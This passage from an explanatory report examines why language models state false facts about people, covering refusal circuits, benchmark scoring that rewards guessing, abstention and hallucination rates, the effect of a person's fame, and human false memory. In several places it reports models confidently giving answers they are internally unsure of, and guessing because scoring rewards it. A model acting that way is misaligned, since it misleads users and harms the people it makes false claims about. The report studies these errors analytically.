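The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku stopped refusing and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the same features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

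### A recognised name and the wrong paper

The same mechanism can explain a false answer about a real person. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, it falsely named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that paper, which introduced the image-recognition network AlexNet. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper of his.

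Batson's name activated none of the known-answer features. When the researchers activated them artificially, Haiku invented a paper for him too, and the effect grew as they turned the features up. Karpathy's name activated several of these features on its own, though more weakly than Jordan's had. These features inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Haiku gave an answer. When the researchers substantially inhibited the known-answer features, Haiku eventually refused.

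Haiku answered because recognising Karpathy's name removed the refusal. His connection with deep learning then made a famous paper in that field, the AlexNet paper, a likely answer. The study does not establish whether Haiku had learned the title of one of Karpathy's real papers. If it had, the AlexNet paper may have overshadowed the right one, and the recognition signal correctly indicated that the model had relevant facts.

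This is the most detailed account so far of an associated-event error, but it rests on a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes. Some interventions failed, such as activating the unknown-name features, which was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers generally had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. A very strong push can change an answer through routes the model doesn't ordinarily use. So the experiments are good evidence that recognition can switch off a refusal, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause of a chatbot's wrong answers in ordinary use.

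### Earlier evidence from Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found signals for known and unknown names in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few interpretable parts. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

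x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ + b

Each d is a fixed *direction*, a list of numbers as long as x, and each a is the strength of that direction in this particular token. The list b is the same for every token. There are far more directions than numbers in x, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token, because the training procedure minimises

‖x − approximation‖² + λ × (number of strengths above zero)

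The squared term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the other term penalises using many directions at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Since each token can use only a few directions, a direction often comes to represent a single idea.

The researchers asked Gemma for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a person or thing as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Each direction then received a separation score:

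score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A direction that is active on 95% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.90. The researchers compared each direction's lowest score across the four categories to find the most general ones. The best direction for known names was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the best one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The clearest directions were in the model's middle layers.

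To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's internal state, a technique called *steering*:

new x = x + αd

The number α sets the strength of the steering. On samples of 100 questions about unknown people and things, the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma refused to answer some without any steering. When the researchers added the unknown direction, it refused almost all of them in every category, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model so that no part of it could write to the unknown direction, but only slightly when they added the known direction.

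These pushes were also strong, about twice the length of x. But the researchers compared them with equally strong pushes along ten random directions from the autoencoder, so strength alone probably doesn't explain the results. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet the directions controlled refusals in the chat version. So fine-tuning probably connected an existing recognition signal to refusal rather than creating a new one. The signal also affects recall. Certain attention heads fetch facts from the tokens of a name, and adding the unknown direction made them attend to the name less, even for names the model had facts about.

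Ferrando and colleagues discarded the cases between their two groups, where the model got exactly one fact right. A court reporter whose name is familiar from bylines but whose biography is missing would probably fall into this middle range, where associated-event errors seem most likely. The study therefore doesn't show whether the known signal rises gradually as a model learns more about someone or is already strong after one or two facts. If it is already strong by then, a little publicity would be enough to switch off the refusal.

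Asking the model directly what it knows is unreliable. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a person or thing, it leaned towards "yes" even for those it didn't know.

### Small models that answer by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, included questions from this neglected middle. The main test put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The answers to the obscure questions were probably in the training data, but a small model would be expected to miss them.

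| Questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| About events after the training cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Qwen got two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. For example, it confidently named the wrong best actor winner for the 1968 Oscars, where Rod Steiger won. It refused only questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. The date in the question therefore seems to trigger the refusals, rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

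Kazei also steered the model towards and away from refusal, with 30 questions of each kind. A push towards refusal, slightly smaller than the internal state, made 97% of the wrong answers begin with the words of a refusal, usually "As of…". But only 30% became actual refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its internal state, had about the same effect. Steering away from refusal made 77% of the refused questions produce wrong answers, while 93% of the right answers stayed right. So the direction controls how the reply begins and has little to do with whether the model has the fact.

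A search through 32,768 features found several that mark a refusal but none that marks an invented answer. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and refuses only in special cases, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If that is right, Qwen can answer a question about an unfamiliar person without a recognition signal first switching off a refusal.

Llama 3.2 3B behaved much more like Haiku. It refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. On PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, it refused 62.9%, compared with 1.7% for Qwen. The default-refusal account would predict this, but frequent refusal doesn't prove that the same mechanism produces it. Llama gave only 12 wrong answers to the questions about later events, too few to test the mechanism clearly with steering.

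The default-refusal account therefore describes only some chatbots. Fine-tuning is the most likely reason for the difference. Meta's description of Llama 3 includes a stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no such stage in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. But the models differ in many other ways, and none in the study had more than 4 billion parameters. The failure to find a feature for invented answers is also weak evidence, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in Qwen's internal state. An automated check also found that 22 of the questions about later events had wrong listed answers or false premises. Such mistakes can make a right answer count as wrong, but they can't explain why Qwen refused none of the obscure questions.

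### Why guessing pays

If fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse, it is odd that so many models still guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the tests that developers use to compare their models. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, the expected scores are

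guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

A guess never scores less than "I don't know", and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and a guess at any of the others has a 20% chance of being right. The model that abstains on the others scores 60, while the one that guesses scores about 68 and ranks higher, even though it gives about 32 false answers.

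Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its grading guide may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't change much as long as the tests that dominate the rankings reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, because the tests still reward a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

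They propose a penalty for wrong answers and an instruction that tells the model how large it is. The test's designer picks a threshold t between 0 and 1 and takes away t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats "I don't know" when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. The two pt terms cancel, which leaves

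p > t

So the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) At a threshold of 0.75, the guessing model in the example would score 68 − 32 × 3 = −28, while the model that abstains would still score 60.

The incentive argument is convincing because the mathematics is simple and school exams that penalise wrong answers work the same way. But it doesn't establish how much of the hallucination in any particular chatbot comes from this cause. Finding out would require training the same model under both scoring rules. The argument also isn't needed to explain why guesses arise in the first place. Kalai and colleagues prove separately that pretraining produces some errors even from perfectly accurate text, with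 a lower limit that depends on how many facts appear in it only once.

The penalty is also the same for every error, so a model loses as many points for getting a film's date wrong as for inventing a fraud conviction. The researchers acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. A developer could still set a much higher threshold for one narrow class of statements, such as claims about people's criminal records. At a threshold of 0.99, a false claim of this kind would lose the model 99 points.

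### When the confidence is misplaced

Under the rule, a model compares its confidence with a threshold, so the rule works only if that confidence is roughly right. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers about people whose names it recognises, but only 60 of the answers are true. Its confidence is above a threshold of 0.75, so it should answer every question. It would then score 60 − 40 × 3 = −60, compared with 0 if it had abstained every time. The rule doesn't prevent the false answers, because the model is already following it when it gives them.

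The same penalty can be more useful in training, where a score of −60 pushes the model away from such answers. But training also needs some cue that separates the 40 false answers from the 60 true ones. If the model's internal states look the same for both, training can only make it refuse more questions of both kinds, much as happened when Wang, Dong and colleagues trained models to refuse in a world where surnames strongly predicted birthplaces.

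Models sometimes answer confidently despite an internal sign of uncertainty. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on testing that accompanied the model's release in July 2026, describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was actually unsure of. Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in Gemma. They set aside the questions it refused and looked for directions that predicted, before the answer began, whether it would be right. The best one was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing, which is too unreliable to block false answers by itself.

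A penalty is much more likely to work in these cases because training can connect the sign of uncertainty to a refusal. It is less likely to work on an error like the one about Karpathy if the known-answer features responded to his name and not to anything the model had learned about his papers.

A model may guess even when told to answer only if it is sure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all false. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, every title was false, although all suited a computer scientist who works on machine learning. Repeating the question exposes guesses like the birthdays, but may miss errors that come from a strong association.

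The researchers suggest checking whether a model acts on its confidence by asking it the same questions at several thresholds. A model with good *behavioural calibration* abstains more as the threshold rises, and at a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be true. The overconfident model above would fail at 0.75, since only 60% of its answers are true. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal state, so outsiders could run it on a commercial chatbot with questions about real people.

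### How often current models abstain

One prominent benchmark already penalises guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, publishes three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
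- The net score adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, on a scale from −100 to 100.
- The hallucination rate is wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. The rest of those questions are ones it declined to answer or answered only partly correctly. Two models that each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions can therefore have different rates. If one answers 80 correctly, its rate is 10/20, or 50%. If the other answers 50 correctly, its rate is 10/50, or 20%.

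At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Fable 5.1 was third with 46. No model ranked in the top three for both accuracy and low hallucination rate.

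If partly right answers count as zero in the net score, the missing figures for two of these models can be calculated from the definitions. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, so it got about 22% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, solving c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54 gives an accuracy c of about 0.59.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | 37% | 10% |
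| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| False answers as a share of those right or wrong | 7% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 has more knowledge, but when it gives an answer, about one in four is false, compared with about one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. The questions are hard, and the company removed the ones most models could answer in October 2026, so both models should do much better on everyday questions.

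Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 leads when there is no penalty, but it loses its lead once the penalty exceeds about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.35. With a penalty of 9 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130, though either model might abstain more if the prompt stated the penalty.

A low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge either, since a program that always refused to answer would score 0%. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis page gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Gemini 4 Argon also seems to achieve its 4% partly by answering fewer questions. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, which means it got no more than about 48% of the questions right.

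A year earlier, the developers' positions were almost reversed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most accurate models but hallucinated at more than three times the lowest rate. All but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the highest net score was barely above zero. The change of questions can't easily explain such a large improvement by Google, especially as the new set is harder. A company can evidently make its models abstain much more within a year, and greater knowledge doesn't automatically make a model abstain.

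Newer versions do not always abstain more often. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, so the extra answers were wrong at least as often as they were right. An earlier model in the same family, Claude Mythos Preview, also guessed often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's April 2026 system card, reports that it answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. Its answers to the remaining 27% must have been wrong, so it gave a false answer to about two-thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

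The newest models have gained accuracy again. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but the ranking doesn't show how often either model guesses.

None of these rates applies directly to false claims about people. The benchmark tests professional and academic subjects, and a model may well abstain more or less often when a user asks about a named person. The benchmark's questions also have right answers, whereas "What was X convicted of?" has none if X has no convictions. Fine-tuning would have to teach the model to reject the question's premise, which is different from teaching it to say that it doesn't know the answer.

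## How a person's fame affects the error rate

How reliable a model is about a person depends partly on *popularity*, the amount of text about a person or thing. A few people are written about a great deal and nearly everyone else very little, which is why researchers call the rarely mentioned majority the *long tail*.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, argues that the usual tests hide how models handle rarely documented facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports that TriviaQA, a popular set of quiz questions, mostly asks about facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents. The birthplace of a local court reporter would appear in fewer than 100.

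### Measures of popularity

Most measures of popularity are substitutes for counts in a model's unpublished training text, and all of them miss something.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Documents that name the person | Whether they are about the person or only by them |
| Documents that contain both the person and the fact | Whether they state the fact |
| Views of the person's Wikipedia page | Everyone without a page, and the amount of text elsewhere |
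| Links to that page | Everyone without a page |
| Perplexity of the name | Which of several people with the name the text is about |
| Citations of the person's papers | Everyone outside research |
| Search results | Whether they concern the person at all |

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a model finds a string of tokens. If a name has n tokens and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

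perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A two-token name whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 has a perplexity of 50. One whose tokens have probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01 has a perplexity of 1,000, which suggests that the name is rarer. But a common name like John Smith will have a low perplexity even when it refers to an obscure person.

The number of search results can be a very misleading measure of fame. Zhong and colleagues, who used citations instead in their authorship study, got 49.3 million results for a paper that nobody had cited, because its title was "Is this tragic or comic". *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven statistics, including page views and Wikipedia article length, and adjusted the result for the type of subject and question. The resulting estimate of difficulty was still a moderate guide at best, with a correlation of −0.40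 with how well models did.

Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, the number of documents naming the subject no longer predicted whether models would answer correctly. The number of bylines that X, the invented court reporter, has would therefore be a poor guide to whether a model can give his birthplace.

### Early evidence that rare subjects produce more errors

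Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that contained both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. People who could see the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

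To test for causation, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletions cut the training text by about 30% and made the retrained model slightly worse overall, so a small part of the drop may not be due to the missing facts.

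*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that uses Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and GPT-Neo, a smaller open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, they scored 19% and 16%, so the larger model's advantage was mostly on popular subjects. Accuracy rose with popularity on questions about who directed a film, but not on questions about which country something was in, probably because models could guess the country from the name.

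A biography contains many claims, so it needs a different kind of test. *FActScore* (2023) had three models write biographies of people of varying fame. Annotators split each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements that make one claim each, and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is

FActScore = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

The three models' average scores were 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, describes the score as essentially a measure of precision, because omissions don't lower a biography's score.

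The score also can't detect mistaken identity. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combined facts about different men named Dick Hanley and still scored 100%, because Wikipedia supported each fact separately. Bing's summary, which attributed another man's prison sentence to the aviation teacher Jeffery Battle, could have scored well for the same reason.

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, extended the method beyond Wikipedia. They took 7,917 names of people and things from real conversations with chatbots, 52% of which had no Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models for a paragraph about each and used software to check the claims against web pages. People were one of the hardest subjects. For example, web pages supported 80% of GPT-3.5's claims about people, compared with 93% of its claims about culture and entertainment.

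Models without web search did much worse on names with high perplexity. In a further comparison, all eight models, including two with web search, did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page. But for these comparisons the researchers counted a paragraph as correct only if every claim in it was supported, and counted a refusal as a failure. Some of the decline may come from models refusing more often to describe obscure subjects, which is what they should do. Sparse web coverage could also make true claims about obscure people look false. When Zhao and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about a fifth to a quarter of the claims the software had marked as unsupported were not mistakes by the model.

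### Citations and false authors

All of those models are now old, but the pattern has persisted. Zhong and colleagues measured it in their three chatbots by comparing the authors each one listed for a paper with the real ones:

error rate = (false names + missing names) / all distinct names in the two lists

If the real authors are A, B and C and the model lists A, B and D, one of the four names is false and one is missing, so the error rate is 50%.

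For papers with no more than two citations, the error rate exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The error rate fell as citations rose in all eight disciplines. After the researchers controlled for field, year, number of authors and title length, each doubling of citations reduced the odds of an error by 34 to 36%.

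As a rough example, suppose the error rate is 98% at two citations, which is odds of 49 to 1. Ten doublings bring the paper to 2,048 citations and multiply the odds by about 0.65¹⁰, or 0.0135. The new odds are 0.66 to 1, so the model still gets about 40% of the names wrong. Most papers are near the high-error end of this range, since the median in the full collection of 1.92 million was seven citations.

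GPT-4o did far better when it only had to choose the right team of authors from four options. Even for papers with no more than two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model usually has the information but fails to retrieve it. But a model could also pick the right team by associating the names with the paper's topic, without having learned who wrote it. The researchers tested a version of this by replacing one author in a wrong option with a real collaborator of the first author. Accuracy fell but stayed far above chance, so association probably explains some of the 79% but not all.

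Models also carry information about how obscure a paper is before they write any names. In the open model Qwen3-32B, the internal state at the end of the question predicted 62% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for the best prediction from the title alone. Suppressing this signal made the model err more often on papers it otherwise got right. In principle, developers could use it to make a model search the web or refuse to answer.

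### Why a base model must make some errors

A *base model* is one that has gone through pretraining but not fine-tuning. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that even perfectly accurate training text leaves a base model with a minimum rate of error on certain facts. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer questions. The minimum depends on the *singleton rate*, which is

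sr = questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training text / N

where N is the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/E with how often those answers occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

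Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million are about famous people, whose birthdays each appear many times, and 20 million are about people whose birthdays appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%.

We can remove one statement at random and treat it as the next one the model will process. The remaining text still contains the birthday if the statement is about a famous person, but not if it is one of the 20 million. So about 20% of the birthdays in new text of the same kind will belong to people whose birthday the model has never seen. This way of estimating what is missing from a sample is called *Good–Turing estimation*, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

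A model that imitates its training text will state birthdays for these unseen people about as often as the text would. It cannot work out the dates, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this example, so the minimum is close to the best such a model can do.

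The 20 million birthdays that appear once in the text matter because their number indicates how many other people the text has left out, and the model must guess about those people. A model could still get all 20 million right by memorising them.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The facts follow no pattern. Every date is equally likely, and one person's birthday gives no clue to another's.
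- The training text is accurate, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.
- The model doesn't abstain more than its training text does. Kalai and Vempala's original version had no abstention at all. The later one allows the text to contain "I don't know", but a calibrated model can use it only about as often as the text does.

Fine-tuning can break the last assumption, that the model is calibrated. A chatbot that refused every question about an unseen birthday would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense, but it would make none of these errors. So the result doesn't show that chatbots must hallucinate.

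The theorem also has little to do with accusations. A yes-or-no question, such as whether X has a criminal record, has only one wrong answer, so 2/E equals 2 and the formula gives a minimum below zero. The theorem doesn't explain errors about facts that appear repeatedly, either. Kalai and Vempala give publications as an example, because a paper's title usually appears in many places. Errors about such facts aren't statistically inevitable for a base model, so false answers such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's about Karpathy's work need another explanation.

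### How often a model answers, and how often it is wrong

Since a chatbot can refuse, its error rate among the questions it answers doesn't tell us how likely a person is to become the subject of a false claim. That probability is

P(false claim) = P(answers) × P(wrong | answers)

Robertson and colleagues report both parts. They asked 25 models for an overview of people and things chosen at random from the Wikidata database, plus three specific facts about each, and told the models to say so if they didn't know enough. The table shows how often four of the models wrote an overview that didn't match the subject. The last column is the product of the other two.

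| Model | Answers | Wrong when it answers | Wrong overview, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 60% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 4% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are about equally reliable when they answer, but GPT-5 mini produces about half as many wrong overviews because it refuses half the questions. Refusing that often also makes it much less useful. The software that judged the overviews agreed with human judges only 78% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

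The stronger models usually identified the subject correctly and then got details wrong. About 40% of their responses got exactly one of the three requested facts wrong. A false detail in an otherwise accurate biography is harder to notice than a description of the wrong person.

### Is a moderately known person most exposed?

As a person becomes better known, a model should answer more of the questions about them and get a smaller share of its answers wrong. Answering more questions raises the chance of a false claim, while being wrong less often lowers it, so the chance could be highest for someone who is moderately well known.

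| Person | Answers | Wrong when it answers | False claims per question | Questions a year | False claims a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private citizen | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 10 | Fewer than 1 |
| Court reporter | 60% | 50% | 30% | 200 | 60 |
| Mayor | 90% | 20% | 18% | 5,000 | 900 |
| Film star | 99% | 3% | 3% | 1,000,000 | About 30,000 |

A question about the court reporter is the most likely to produce a false claim, because he is familiar enough for the model to answer but not well enough documented for the answer to be reliable. The film star still has by far the most false claims in total, because so many people ask about her.

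The peak disappears if the model never refuses. The chance of a false claim then equals the error rate among answers, which is highest for the private citizen, at 90%. Some models behave roughly like this, such as the small Qwen model that refused none of Kazei's obscure questions. A person's risk therefore depends on both their fame and how developers have trained the model to refuse.

Evidence supports both halves of the argument. Zhong and colleagues showed that when models have to answer, errors become rarer as popularity rises. The best evidence on refusals comes from *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026). Jung and Gonen made up over 60,000 technical terms and names of events, places and works, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and checked that none appeared in a huge collection of text. Most of the models they compared refused more often when asked about invented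 things than about common ones.

Models responded to rare things more like invented things than like common ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject, refusal rates for rare and invented things correlated at 0.755, compared with 0.322 for common and invented things. However, the set contains no people, and companies may have trained their models to be more careful about people.

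The error rate also depended on the wording of the question. Six widely used models treated an invented thing as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Larger models sometimes made more errors than smaller ones. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gave an answer 36% of the time when asked where invented things were located or took place, compared with 4% for the version with 8 billion.

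No study has yet measured a peak in the error rate among moderately known people. Zhong and colleagues found that the gap between recalling authors and recognising them was widest for moderately well-known papers, but that gap compares two kinds of test and doesn't measure how often a chatbot would volunteer a false name. Robertson and colleagues recorded refusals and errors separately but didn't break them down by popularity. Zhao and colleagues recorded refusals and used perplexity to measure the rarity of each name, so their data could provide a first test, although perplexity is a poor measure of fame.

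*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is the closest thing to a test on a moderately known person. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, asked models for his own biography and checked every claim himself. He says he tested 29 models, but his ranking lists 33. Thirteen made no errors, while Grok 4 made nine and the open model GPT-OSS-20B made at least ten.

Many of the errors were plausible for someone in his field. One DeepSeek model credited him with a tool that his former students had made without him, and Grok 4 named the wrong doctoral supervisor. Several models gave him research grants or awards he had never received. Most of these associated-event errors were flattering.

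Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two, and GPT-5.2 made none. But Monperrus asked each model only once, so differences this small could be chance. His ranking also doesn't adjust error counts for the length of the biography. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote the longest, about eight times as long. Some of the 13 error-free models may also have avoided errors by declining to give details, since six of them used the phrase "I don't have" somewhere in their answers.

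Monperrus considers himself representative of average people, but unlike most people, he has published research. His results show that a moderately known person can be the subject of many false claims. They don't show that models make more false claims about him than about people who are more or less famous, because that would require running the same test on them.

### Risks for famous people, and for their namesakes

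A model has more correct information about a famous person, but it also writes more about them. Suppose 2% of its claims about a film star are false and her biography contains 30 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. For a little-known person, with a 10% error rate and a biography of five claims, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Each claim about the star is one-fifth as likely to be false, but her biography is slightly more likely to contain an error.

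Zhao and colleagues looked at 5,891 subjects that five leading models of the time were all willing to describe. They found support for 95% of GPT-4o's claims about these subjects, but only 40% of its descriptions were free of errors.

Famous people also attract more false stories, and these end up in training text. A model can repeat a popular rumour about a celebrity because it has learned that text well. Kalai and colleagues point out that base models can repeat such errors, although fine-tuning removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The singleton theorem doesn't cover these errors, because it assumes the training text is accurate.

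*When Not to Trust Language Models* found that web search improved answers about obscure subjects but could make large models worse on popular ones, because the retrieved passage was sometimes misleading. In answers from two search-based models, Zhao and colleagues examined 119 claims that their software had marked as unsupported. For 18% of these claims, the web pages contradicted one another, for instance by giving two job titles for the same Microsoft researcher. For 44%, the model had the right pages but misreported them. These systems date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones probably search more reliably, but the false 2026 report of Sam Altman's death shows that vandals still target famous people's pages.

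A private citizen who shares a name with a film star or a notorious criminal can also be at greater risk of false claims. A model may recognise the name and answer as readily as it would about the famous person, despite having almost no facts about the private citizen. In the invented table, combining the film star's 99% chance of an answer with the private citizen's 90% chance of an error would give a false claim in 89% of cases. The real figure would depend on how clearly the user's question identified the right person.

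The benchmarks measure this risk poorly because their designers tried to avoid ambiguous names. Zhao and colleagues removed names with more than one meaning, Robertson and colleagues added birth and death years to their questions about people, and Monperrus has no known namesakes. These choices make sense for testing factual knowledge, but they leave out people like Jeffery Battle, who can be confused with someone of a similar name.

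## What human false memory explains and what it does not

People also connect events with the wrong person, sometimes with complete confidence. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for about a century, and writers on AI borrow their vocabulary when they say that a chatbot "misremembers" or "confabulates". The comparison is useful if it helps us predict or prevent a language model's false claims. But people and models can make the same mistake for different reasons, so using a familiar word without testing the comparison can mislead.

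### Remembering a word that was never on the list

In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task, participants study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream". All are associated with "sleep", which is not on the list. Psychologists call the missing word the *critical lure*.

James Deese devised the method in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). In their first experiment, participants studied lists of 12 words and then recalled as many as they could. They wrongly recalled the lure 40% of the time. With a larger set of 15-word lists, the figure rose to 55%.

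Participants then took a recognition test, deciding for each word whether it had been on a list. They accepted 72% of the lures for lists they had only studied and 81% for lists they had also tried to recall. They accepted words they had actually studied slightly less often, at 65% and 79%. They accepted only 16% of the lures for lists they had never studied, so studying the associated words raised false recognition by at least 56 percentage points. Many participants also reported that they specifically remembered the lure appearing on the list.

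The effect is easy to reproduce. Miller and Wolford (1999) call the method reliable and cite several research groups that adopted it within a few years. But the strength of the effect depends heavily on the words used. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. At least 60% of participants falsely remembered some lures, while far fewer falsely remembered others, so there is no single human error rate for a machine to match.

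### Filling gaps with what is usual

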